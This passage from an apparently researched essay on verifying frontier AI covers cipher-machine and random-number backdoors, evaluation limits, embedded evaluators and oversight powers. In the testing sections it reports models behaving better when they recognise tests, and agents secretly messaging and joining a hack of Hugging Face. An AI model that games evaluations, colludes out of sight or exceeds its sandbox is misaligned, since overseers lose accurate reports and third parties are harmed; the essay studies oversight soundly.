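Whoever issues the credentials can shut people out. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the programmes as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. The companies offer only limited ways to challenge a decision. If someone remains ineligible for Daybreak after verification, OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn the result or explain the checks behind it. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions. In 2026 OpenAI found a fault in its verification process and removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue. It apologised, but those affected had to reapply with no guarantee of regaining access. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

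If an independent issuer, such as a professional body, vouched for security testers, an AI company could not refuse a particular critic or competitor, because it would not know who was applying. However, the professional body would then have the power to refuse that person a credential.

With several issuers, a person whom one wrongly rejected could apply to another, but any limit per person would be weaker. If five issuers each gave her a credential with its own secret key, she could use five times the allowance. The issuers could prevent this by comparing their membership lists, perhaps with private set intersection. But they could then share their refusals as well, and if one issuer wrongly rejected someone, the other four might reject her too.

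## Crypto AG and Dual_EC_DRBG as subverted security suppliers

The faults at NEAR AI and Venice were accidents, but a supplier can also weaken a security product on purpose. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. The US National Security Agency (NSA) very probably planted a weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that became an American standard. Buyers could not check either product themselves, so they relied on Switzerland's reputation for neutrality or on the US government's approval.

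### A Swiss company with secret owners

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish inventor, supplied code machines to American troops in the Second World War and founded Crypto AG in Switzerland in 1952. Gizmodo dates the CIA's first deal with Hagelin's earlier firm to 1951. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, signed an agreement in Munich to run Crypto AG together, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). The two agencies paid $5.75 million for the company, Greg Miller reported in *The intelligence coup of the century* (2020).

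Crypto AG sold equipment to more than 120 countries. The Daily Herald lists Iran, India, Pakistan, Latin American military juntas and the Vatican among its customers. The Soviet Union and China did not buy from it, but the agencies learned about both by reading other governments' messages about their dealings with them. The United States read Iranian messages during the hostage crisis that began in 1979 and passed Argentine messages to Britain during the Falklands War. At the operation's peak, Crypto AG's machines accounted for at least 40 percent of the foreign messages that the NSA decoded and about 90 percent of the BND's diplomatic reports.

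The BND came to fear exposure and left at the end of 1993. The CIA bought its share for $17 million and carried on alone until 2018, when the owners split up the company and sold it. One successor, CyOne Security, kept the Swiss government as a customer, while another, Crypto International, took over the foreign business.

The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television revealed the operation in February 2020. They relied on a secret CIA history from 2004 and a German oral history from 2008. GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, then obtained the CIA history and had no doubt that it was authentic, although some details about Switzerland were wrong.

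### Why the buyers could not tell

Crypto AG's machines encrypted messages, and the intended recipients could read them. The company made "strong" versions for some customers and "weak" ones for others. The NSA had helped design the encryption algorithm in the weak versions so that its codebreakers needed far less work. A buyer who searched a machine for a hidden transmitter would have found nothing. To recognise the weakness, a country needed cryptographers nearly as good as the NSA's, and a country that had them could have designed its own machines.

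People inside the company did give warnings. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) describes how Crypto AG's former head of research told the Swiss federal police in 1977 that German and American intelligence owned the company and ordered the weaknesses. The police consulted the army's signals office, which recommended examining a suspect machine from abroad. The office did not get one until 1982, and a year later it reported that it could neither prove nor rule out manipulation. It had found that the machine's circuits did not match the user manual, but it then turned to the security of Switzerland's own equipment.

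Other warnings were public. Documents released in the 1970s included incriminating letters between Hagelin and an NSA pioneer, and careless remarks by President Reagan later hinted at what the Americans could read. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, and accused him of spying, though he had not known that his machines were rigged. Crypto AG dismissed him after his return in 1993, and the press covered his story widely. Several countries cancelled or suspended contracts, but Iran soon started buying again, according to Greg Miller.

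The Swiss police investigated again in 1994 and questioned Bühler and 20 other current and former staff and directors. Two of them could describe manipulation, while the rest knew only rumours. The police traced the company's ownership as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein, but closed the inquiry in 1995 without identifying the owners.

GPDel found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had by then known about Crypto AG's owners and weak machines for more than a year, since autumn 1993. The service told the police that it had no sign of foreign intelligence behind the company, and began working to break the weak machines' encryption itself. It later obtained the technical details with American consent. GPDel concluded that the Swiss authorities therefore shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did.

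GPDel, the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence, considered it legal for the Swiss and American services to use Crypto AG together to spy abroad. Its main objection was that the Swiss service kept this from every defence minister until 2019. In 2017 the head of the service refused to accept a written note about it. When GPDel asked about cryptography in 2007, it received a fact sheet stating that many manufacturers weakened their products at the request of the United States and its allies. But nobody told the committee that Swiss companies were doing this or that the Swiss service knew, so the service controlled what its overseer learned.

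### The hidden key in Dual_EC_DRBG

Computers need random numbers to make cryptographic keys. They usually start from a small secret number, called the state, and calculate a long series of random-looking numbers from it. Anyone who learns the state can predict every later number and work out the keys.

In 2006 NIST, the US standards agency, approved four methods for doing this. One was Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had designed. It uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a set of points that mathematicians can add together by a fixed rule. Adding Q to itself *s* times gives the point sQ. This is easy to calculate, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from sQ to *s*. If the secret state is *s*, each step of the generator produces

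output = x(sQ)

next state = x(sP)

where x( ) means the first coordinate of the point. Some number *d* always links the two public points, so that P = dQ. It follows that

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

Someone who knows *d* can therefore recover the point sQ from an output, multiply it by *d* to get the next state, and predict every later output.

In a small example that uses powers in place of multiples and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, Q is 2 and P is 16. Since 2^4 = 16, the hidden number *d* is 4.

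| Step | Secret state *s* | Output (2^s) | Next state (16^s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 9 |

An eavesdropper who sees the first output, 9, and knows that *d* is 4 can calculate the next state, 9^4, which is 6. She can then predict the next two outputs, 18 and 16. The real generator leaves 2 of the 32 bytes out of each output, but that gives her only 65,536 possibilities to try.

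Whoever chooses Q can pick *d* first and calculate Q from it, but someone who receives the finished Q has no practical way to find *d* or to tell whether anyone else knows it. The NSA generated the Q in NIST's standard, and nobody outside the agency has established how.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out the problem at a conference in 2007 but did not accuse anyone of planting it. In a thread reproduced by Muffett in *Matt Green on the NSA Juniper Backdoor revelations & strong-arming*, the cryptographer Matthew Green recalled that many experts accepted that someone could exploit the design but assumed that nobody would. The generator remained in the standard.

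Dual_EC_DRBG was the default random number generator in BSAFE, a widely used encryption toolkit from RSA Security, from 2004 to 2013. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made the generator the default. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

In September 2013 the New York Times, drawing on documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, strongly implied that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST advised against using the generator, reopened the standard for public comment and removed Dual_EC_DRBG in 2014. An outside advisory committee told NIST to build enough expertise to reject the NSA's advice when necessary. Nobody has published the *d* that matches the NSA's Q, so the evidence of a backdoor is strong but circumstantial.

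### How an intruder replaced Juniper's constant

The American company Juniper Networks sold NetScreen firewalls, which many organisations used for virtual private networks (VPNs), or encrypted links between distant computers. In 2008 it added Dual_EC_DRBG to the firewalls' operating system, ScreenOS. CyberScoop reports that Juniper told congressional investigators it did this "at the request of a customer", which it refused to name. *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers* (2021), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by The Star, cites employees who said the Pentagon had tied some future contracts to the generator.

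Juniper chose its own Q instead of using the NSA's. It has never explained how, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone knew the matching *d*. In 2013 it gave customers a further assurance that ScreenOS was safe, saying that Dual_EC_DRBG only supplied starting values to a second generator, which would hide the raw output that an attacker needs.

Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered the software and found that the second generator never ran. The program would run it only while a counter was at 31 or below, but another routine had just set the counter to 32. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS had missed this, as had several experienced researchers who already suspected a bug in that part of the code.

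In the same 2008 release, a random number that the firewall sends unencrypted at the start of a VPN connection grew from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs to see about 26 bytes to recover the state, so this change made the attack practical. Checkoway and colleagues know of no cryptographic benefit from the extra length, but could not determine from the software why Juniper's engineers made the change. To test the attack, they bought a Juniper firewall, installed a Q whose *d* they knew, and decrypted VPN connections from recorded traffic alone.

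In 2012 an intruder changed Juniper's source code, replacing Q and updating the answer that the software expected in a self-test. Official releases contained the new Q until Juniper announced the breach in December 2015. During that time, anyone who knew the *d* for Juniper's original Q could no longer read the traffic, but the intruder presumably could. The output looked as random as before, so no test of the output could have revealed the change. The Star attributes the change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing an internal Juniper document and two people involved in the investigation. Juniper first restored its own Q and agreed to remove Dual_EC_DRBG only after the press covered the researchers' findings.

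NSA staff use the term NOBUS, for "nobody but us", to describe a weakness that only they can exploit. Juniper's case shows how easily that advantage can be lost. Adding a backdoor to sound software usually requires extensive changes, but Juniper's intruder only had to replace one constant. The Swiss service also learned to exploit Crypto AG's weaknesses, as did Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Sweden, which belonged to an intelligence alliance with Germany. Escrowed identity for anonymous customers would be vulnerable to the same attack as Juniper's firewalls. Someone who replaced the official keyholders' public key in the customers' software with their own could unmask the customers in the keyholders' place.

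### Which countermeasures would have worked

States that wanted to verify an AI agreement might buy their network taps from a company in a neutral country, or adopt a common standard for attestation. Several countermeasures could protect them from a compromised supplier, but none would have worked in every case described here.

| Countermeasure | Crypto AG's weak machines | The NSA's Q in the standard | The intruder's Q at Juniper |
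|---|---|---|---|
| Open design | Probably, once outside experts had studied the algorithms | Exposed the risk within about a year | Yes, if outsiders compared versions of the code |
| Reproducible builds | No, the design itself was weak | No, a faithful copy had the same weakness | Only if the source code was public |
| Constants with a public derivation | No, the weakness was in the algorithm | Yes | Yes |
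| Several suppliers | Only if the suppliers were really independent and buyers combined their products | Yes, if a second, sound generator had masked the output | Yes, under the same condition |
| Random teardown | Perhaps, by comparing different buyers' machines | No, every copy was the same | Yes, by comparing the firmware with an older version |

Crypto AG's customers trusted a seller from a neutral country, and switching to a competitor might not have helped them. According to Swissinfo, Omnisec, also Swiss and one of Crypto AG's main rivals, allegedly sold manipulated devices to Swiss federal agencies and the bank UBS. Crypto Museum adds that the CIA bought two more European cipher companies after the BND left. A second supplier helps most when an attacker has to defeat both, such as when the customer encrypts every message with one company's machine and then again with the other's.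 For AI oversight, two suppliers from rival states would probably be better than two from neutral states, because they are less likely to share a secret owner. The prototype for tracking warheads combines hash functions for a similar reason.

Random teardown works best when buyers share their findings. A government that dismantled its own Crypto AG machine had nothing to compare it with, but comparing a weak machine with a strong one would have raised questions. Parties to an AI treaty could likewise compare samples from one another's shipments.

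Comparing copies cannot reveal a flaw that all of them share. This weakens an argument in the technical report on the Gemini evaluations, which accepts closed firmware partly because all customers receive the same version. All users of the Dual_EC_DRBG standard also received the same Q, but the standard still favoured whoever knew *d*. Identical firmware could likewise contain a weakness that only one party can use.

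A publicly derived constant would have been the best defence against both false versions of Q. NIST could have published a sentence, hashed it and converted the result into a point on the curve by a fixed procedure. Nobody would then have known *d*, and anyone could have repeated the calculation. If Juniper had done the same, a customer could have discovered the replacement in 2012. A designer could not have tried many innocent-looking sentences until one gave a weak result, as is possible with some other kinds of constant, because finding *d* is equally hard for every point produced this way.

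Some zero-knowledge proof systems carry a closely related risk. Their public parameters come from a secret number, and anyone who keeps that number can forge proofs of false statements. An overseer can avoid this by choosing a system that has no such secret. Alternatively, many parties can generate the parameters together, which is safe as long as at least one of them destroys their share of the secret.

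Reproducible builds alone would have done little to expose the tampering at Juniper. The intruder had changed the source code, so a faithful build of it would have contained the new Q and produced a matching hash. If the source code had been public, outsiders would at least have seen that an important constant had changed without explanation.

Someone must also have the skill and authority to act on what these checks reveal. Openness exposed the risk in Dual_EC_DRBG by 2007, but NIST kept the algorithm in the standard for years afterwards. GPDel argues that the ability to check cipher machines is inseparable from the ability to break them, and credits Swiss expertise with helping to keep the government's own devices secure. It concludes that only domestic suppliers can guarantee secure cryptography for the state. Omnisec is an awkward counterexample, because it was a domestic supplier whose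 weak devices the authorities noticed only in the mid-2000s. A smaller state that joined an AI agreement without its own cryptographers would depend on another country's experts to judge whether the equipment was safe.

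## What the cases show can and cannot be verified about frontier AI

Crypto AG's customers could not check what they were buying. The other cases allowed some verification, though usually less than the people checking wanted.

| Case | Fact checked | Who sees the raw material | Who must be trusted | Who chose the question | What a cheat would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini evaluations | A model's answers to secret test questions | Evaluators see the questions, Google the weights | Google and the chip makers | The evaluators, with Google's approval | Submit a better-behaved model |
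| Private AI services | Which software handles a prompt | The user | The chip maker and whoever reviews the code | The provider | Exploit a fault in approved software, or steal a signing key |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A committed model gave a certain result | The developer | The mathematics and the proof software | The auditor or the developer | Use a different model elsewhere |
| Six-layer proposal | Declared computing follows the rules, and no large computing is undeclared | The developer | The makers of the trusted cluster and sensors | The states that sign | Hide a data centre or fake a training record |
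| Warhead inspection | An object matches a reference warhead | The host | Whoever guards the reference | Both states | Swap the reference, or guess the inspector's random choices |
| Secure multiparty statistics | A total or an average | Each contributor sees its own data | Server operators, not to collude | The organisers | Enter false figures |
| Research environments | A finding about a population | The data holder and, in most facilities, approved researchers | The data holder | The researcher, with approval | Supply incomplete records |
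| DNA and photo screening | Whether an item is on a list | The customer and, for DNA, the manufacturer | Whoever compiles the list | Whoever compiles the list | Alter or split the item, or use a provider that does not screen |
| Anonymous credentials | A customer has an attribute or is within a limit | The issuer | The issuer | The service | Borrow or steal a credential |
| Crypto AG and Dual_EC_DRBG | None that buyers could check themselves | Spies who knew the weakness | The supplier or standards body | The supplier or standards body | Weaken the algorithm or replace a constant |

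The clearest successes so far are the Gemini evaluations, the statistics on pay and student employment, OpenSAFELY and SecureDNA. In each, the parties agreed on a narrow question before anyone used the secrets, and the holders had their own reasons to cooperate. Google wanted a score that sceptics would believe, and DNA manufacturers do not want to sell a virus to a terrorist.

Checks on the inputs were less consistent. The Estonian study could use existing official records, but the Boston survey and the Gemini evaluations had to rely on whatever the participants submitted.

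The cases differ most in how much a participant could gain by cheating. A Boston employer stood to gain almost nothing by misreporting its payroll, while a state that passed off dummies as warheads would keep its weapons. Nobody has yet tried the warhead protocol or the six layers on a party with that much to hide. An AI developer's incentive to cheat probably falls between these two, and is closer to the state's when a bad result would delay a valuable product.

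### Verifiable now, at small scale

An overseer can already verify that a particular model gave particular results on particular tests. The Gemini evaluations did this for a model running on one chip, but they required some trust in Google. Zero-knowledge proofs can do it without trusted hardware for models far smaller than frontier models.

Commercial products lag behind these prototypes. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of overseeing deployed models, based on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon documented in May 2026. The table shows the ones that matter most for verification.

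| Mechanism | Readiness | What the four companies offered | What an overseer would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation that a model ran in an enclave | Near term (2–3 years) | Google and Amazon rent out enclaves | Attestation for the companies' own model services |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an output | Needs research (5–10 years) | Nothing | A proof fast enough for a large model |
| Certificate linking each answer to its prompt, weights and enclave | Needs research (5–10 years) | Nothing | A working product |
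| Signed reasoning and tool calls | Deployable | Anthropic and Google sign them | A signature that outsiders can use as proof |
| Reports of test results | Deployable | OpenAI, Google and Amazon provide tools | A signature, or any evidence beyond the developer's word |
| Visible reasoning | Deployable | Full text or summaries, depending on the company | Assurance that the text reflects how the model reached its answer |

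Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms count as deployable, which means only that a commercial product exists to build on. These include usage records and rate limits. Ansari found none adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. The ratings are largely one person's judgement; a second rater repeated seven and agreed exactly on five. The survey also leaves out Apple and the smaller companies that already sell private inference, so enclaves are somewhat closer to ordinary use than "near term" suggests.

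### Plausible after more engineering

Claims about training, such as that a run used a stated amount of computing and a stated dataset, are harder to verify. The random re-runs in the six-layer proposal could test such a claim, but nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier run. Existing proofs and signed records mostly cover fine-tuning, and none can show that the labels on the data are true.

Proof that the public is using the tested model also belongs in this group, and is probably the closest to completion.

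If a developer cooperates, people can answer some of these questions sooner. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. No current protocol could have established that. However, METR worked from data Anthropic supplied, and evidence of that kind would not satisfy a rival state.

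### Out of reach of these tools

None of these tools can show that a developer has no other model. Tracking chips makes a large training run harder to hide, but the weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on a portable drive, so a developer can keep a hidden copy indefinitely.

A company's best models may be ones the public has never seen. According to The Indian Express, METR's report described three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026. METR knew them by codenames Anthropic had supplied, and an evaluator in that position learns only about the models the company discloses.

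The tools also cannot show that a test measures the danger it is meant to measure, or that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Both claims concern behaviour outside the test, where there is no completed calculation for the tools to verify.

### Why a passed test does not make a system safe

Part of the difficulty is statistical. If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the overseer can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, provided the tests resemble those uses. A model that handles ten million requests a day could still fail on almost 10,000 of them.

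The tests often do not resemble real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that results are hard to apply outside the settings of the test. Ability is also becoming harder to measure as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem for skills that could speed up AI research.

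A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, misbehaves in 2 percent of other situations, and recognises 95 percent of tests. An evaluator running 2,000 tests would see about 2 failures instead of 40. A zero-knowledge proof would still confirm this misleading result. Keeping the questions secret from the developer does not help either, because the model still has to read them.

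Some evidence supports this concern. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching. One remedy is to build tests from real requests, but private inference would make those requests harder to collect.

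Developers can also choose which results to publish. Trask and colleagues cite a study by Singh and colleagues reporting that one developer tested 27 private versions of a model on a popular public leaderboard and published only the best score. A proof of that score would be valid, but it would leave out the other 26 results. An overseer would need the developer to commit to a model before testing and to disclose every attempt.

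Evaluators also often have little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, five business days to test OpenAI's model Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. According to NPR, a voluntary standard for evaluators says that at least 20 business days are often necessary.

The system can change after the test. Ansari argues that more and more of a model's ability comes from how it is used, through repeated attempts, longer reasoning, tools and memory. A capability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design might take only 10^24 in another that does more computing when it answers. The second model's training compute would be a tenth of the European Union's threshold for presuming systemic risk. If a customer gives a model new tools, the hash of its weights stays the same, so an attestation of the weights would still match the audit.

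Tests are still among the best evidence available. Mallen thinks they provide fairly strong evidence that current AI systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. That conclusion depends on how researchers interpret many experiments, and a verified score could provide only one piece of the evidence for it.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, AI companies began promising another kind of check, in which outside evaluators work inside the company and keep its secrets. Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It includes a pledge to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator"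 assess safety practices, NPR reports.

Anthropic went further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic's employees can talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication but can demand redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR can publicly say whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

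OpenAI's version is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says the work supports its commitments under the accord. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

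Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved. A critic told Boise State Public Radio, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but objects that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

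### What access reveals and what it costs

People with access can ask questions nobody thought of beforehand. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. A verification protocol could have certified which model took the test and what it scored, but it would have revealed the message board only if someone had thought to ask about one.

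Evaluators can also disagree with the company's judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR used a private version of the risk report and other internal data to reach that view.

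The public cannot check most of that reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could help other developers speed up, but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. His reason is plausible, but outsiders have to take METR's word for the conclusions. Redactions need not be this heavy. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that, except where noted, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions.

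Evaluators also depend on the companies' goodwill. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes donations and accepts no payment for this work, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with their employees. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

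Employees may also hesitate to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in the Hugging Face report, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration, according to thezvi. Under the new terms, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

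Government evaluators would not need a company's goodwill, but their work can also go unchecked by outsiders. Under a June 2026 executive order, the director of the NSA sets a classified threshold for models' hacking ability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that no outside expert could catch an error. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money.

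Some of the tools in the ten cases could make embedded evaluators less dependent on the company. METR could publish a commitment to its unredacted report, so a court or later reader could confirm that nobody had rewritten it. It could run its own secret tests on unreleased models in an enclave instead of relying on the company's scores. Evaluators could also pick employees to interview at random, much as a warhead inspector picks detectors, so the company could not choose the witnesses.

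## Whether private verification reconciles strong oversight with dispersed power

Embedded evaluators depend on the companies they examine, but an overseer that depended on nobody would pose a different danger. An overseer has four powers: seeing what a developer is doing, choosing which questions to ask, punishing the developer or switching off its machines, and controlling the tools used for checking. Private verification, which checks a fact without exposing the material behind it, reduces the power to see. It limits the other three much less, and some versions would create a new power to switch machines off.

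### The optimists' case

In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler argues that people can protect themselves from rogue AI and bioterrorism without accepting invasive surveillance. The common view that they must choose between the two assumes that whoever runs a monitoring system can see everything it collects. Drexler would instead have AI software search the raw data inside a sealed system and report only specific threats. Human investigators would get a limited number of questions, each about a particular case.

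Bluemke and colleagues argue that these tools could also let more people take part in oversight, because small organisations could audit information that they cannot see. A children's charity could write a test, have a developer run it on a secret model, and receive proof of the result. Bluemke and colleagues imagine a network in which many interest groups submit tests and the maker of an educational app can confirm that its version of a model passed the relevant ones. Groups that own valuable data could also bargain with developers, for instance by offering access only in return for information about accidents. This wider participation is probably the best reason to expect private verification to disperse power. A developer can reasonably refuse to show its model weights to a small charity, but it no longer has that reason to refuse an audit if the charity never receives the weights.

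Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder who criticised personhood credentials, wants to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves without relying on a central authority. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls this "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He distrusts central control because central authorities are often dangerous themselves. He thinks a military is the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and expects governments to exempt their own armed forces from safety rules.

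Buterin would first make people legally liable for the harm their AI causes. If that proved too weak, he would add a trusted chip to industrial AI hardware. The hardware would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, all signed an approval every week. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not stop civilian companies while letting an army continue. He wants to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency.

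### The power to see

In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway (2015) questions whether such tools favour the weak. "Cryptography rearranges power," he writes, but the surrounding system determines who gains. Ordinary encryption lets a person with few resources keep a secret from a state, while a film company can use the same mathematics to control what customers do with films they have paid for.

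Rogaway applies this argument to differential privacy. In the usual model, the organisation that holds a database is trusted and the people who query it are adversaries. He thinks past breaches show that the main danger comes from the holder and from anyone who obtains the whole database, such as a thief or a secret government programme. People who promote differential privacy rarely mention the option of collecting less data. Rogaway fears that the method gives companies "another means of whitewash".

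He put this to Ilya Mironov, an expert on differential privacy, who replied that the roles are flexible. A company can treat its own analysts as adversaries, or individuals can keep their data and compute the answers together. Rogaway answered that a centralised design would almost always win because it is efficient and familiar, and because authorities want to hold the data. The Danish auction and the Estonian student study are exceptions, since nobody gathered the readable records in one place. But those projects began with several parties who refused to pool their data, and a company or agency that already holds all the data has much less reason to split it up.

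Rogaway also attacks a proposal that closely resembles Drexler's. In 2014 Dan Kaufman of DARPA, the US military's research agency, imagined the government collecting everyone's data in encrypted form. A court would approve a list of search terms, and the search would return only the number of people who matched, such as 12. The court and the intelligence agency would then each turn a key to reveal the 12 names. Rogaway called this "utter nonsense". Kaufman had not explained who would hold which keys and data, and he assumed that the government needed to collect everything.

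Drexler's limits on questions would partly answer this objection by restricting what investigators could do with the collection. But the collection would still exist, and a later government could remove the limits. The objection is weaker when the overseer is checking a few AI developers. Rogaway notes that many cypherpunks, activists who promoted cryptography as a defence against power, wanted privacy for individuals and transparency for governments and corporate elites. That view is consistent with checking how a large company trains its models, but not with searching every customer's prompts.

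### The power to choose the question

An overseer that learns only "yes" or "no" can still do harm by asking a bad question. For example, it could ask whether a company's model criticises the president and withhold a licence if the answer is yes, even if the cryptography kept everything else about the model private. SecureDNA would have a similar problem if nobody could inspect the hazards it added to its database.

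Bluemke and colleagues would reduce this power by letting many groups submit tests and requiring several parties to approve sensitive ones. If an overseer avoided awkward questions, another group could ask them. The proposal would help less against an overseer that asked improper questions, unless the other parties could block them. Someone would also have to decide which tests a developer must pass before releasing a model.

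The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen raises a different problem in *Transparency is Surveillance*. He argues that close monitoring pushes experts to act only on reasons that outsiders can understand, which wastes much of their expertise. Suppose a safety researcher distrusts a model because of a pattern she cannot yet explain. If her company's licence depends on a fixed set of tests, her managers may tell her to work on the tests instead. Private verification could make this worse, because it works best with questions that a program can answer exactly.

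Evaluators who work inside a company can follow up on such a suspicion, as METR did with OpenAI's agents, but they have to see far more to do it. A regulator could use private tests for routine checks and send people in when something looks wrong. This would limit what the regulator sees most of the time, but it would still need the right to extensive access for those inspections.

### The power to punish or switch off

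Some critics think private verification gives an overseer too little power. In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue against equating the ability to see a system with the ability to govern it. Even a perfect proof that a model failed a safety test does little if the developer can release the model anyway.

The optimists can reply that other people can act on a public proof. Customers can switch to a competitor, a court can use the proof as evidence, and another state can respond to a broken promise. Buterin's liability rules would work this way, without an overseer that approves each model. However, they require that someone can pay for the damage and that courts can reach the people responsible. Buterin concedes that liability does not solve the problem of militaries and others above the law.

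Other critics worry that the overseer will gain too much power, because hardware that reports how a chip is used can also be made to control it. Reliable attestation needs a protected component that the chip's owner cannot alter. Once that component can detect unapproved software, it can also block it. If the component accepts updates from the manufacturer, a government might need only a new law and a software update to turn a reporting system into one that can disable the chip.

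A bipartisan group of American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to help detect smuggled AI chips. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the bill would require tracking technology and allow further measures, including remote kill switches. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes a lawmaker's proposal that combined location checks with restrictions on starting the chip.

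NVIDIA's August 2025 response, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that a built-in off-switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, and points out that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar use its processors. NVIDIA accepts monitoring software that customers choose and control, but such software would be of little use against a customer who wanted to hide something.

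NVIDIA's warning about a single point of failure is sound, even though the company has a commercial interest in selling chips that no government can disable. Anyone who stole the controlling key could shut down a large part of the world's computing. NVIDIA's argument against secret backdoors is less relevant to Buterin's scheme, because everyone would know about the mechanism and no single body could keep the machines running.

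The best answer to the fear that an overseer could control chips directly is to keep the reporting device separate from the chip. A power sensor clipped to a cable can report how heavily a machine is being used, but it cannot stop the machine. The external sensors and network taps in the six-layer proposal are safer in this respect than new features inside the chip. The overseer could still punish a violation with fines or sanctions, but people would have to decide to impose them, and the accused could contest them.

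### The power over the tools

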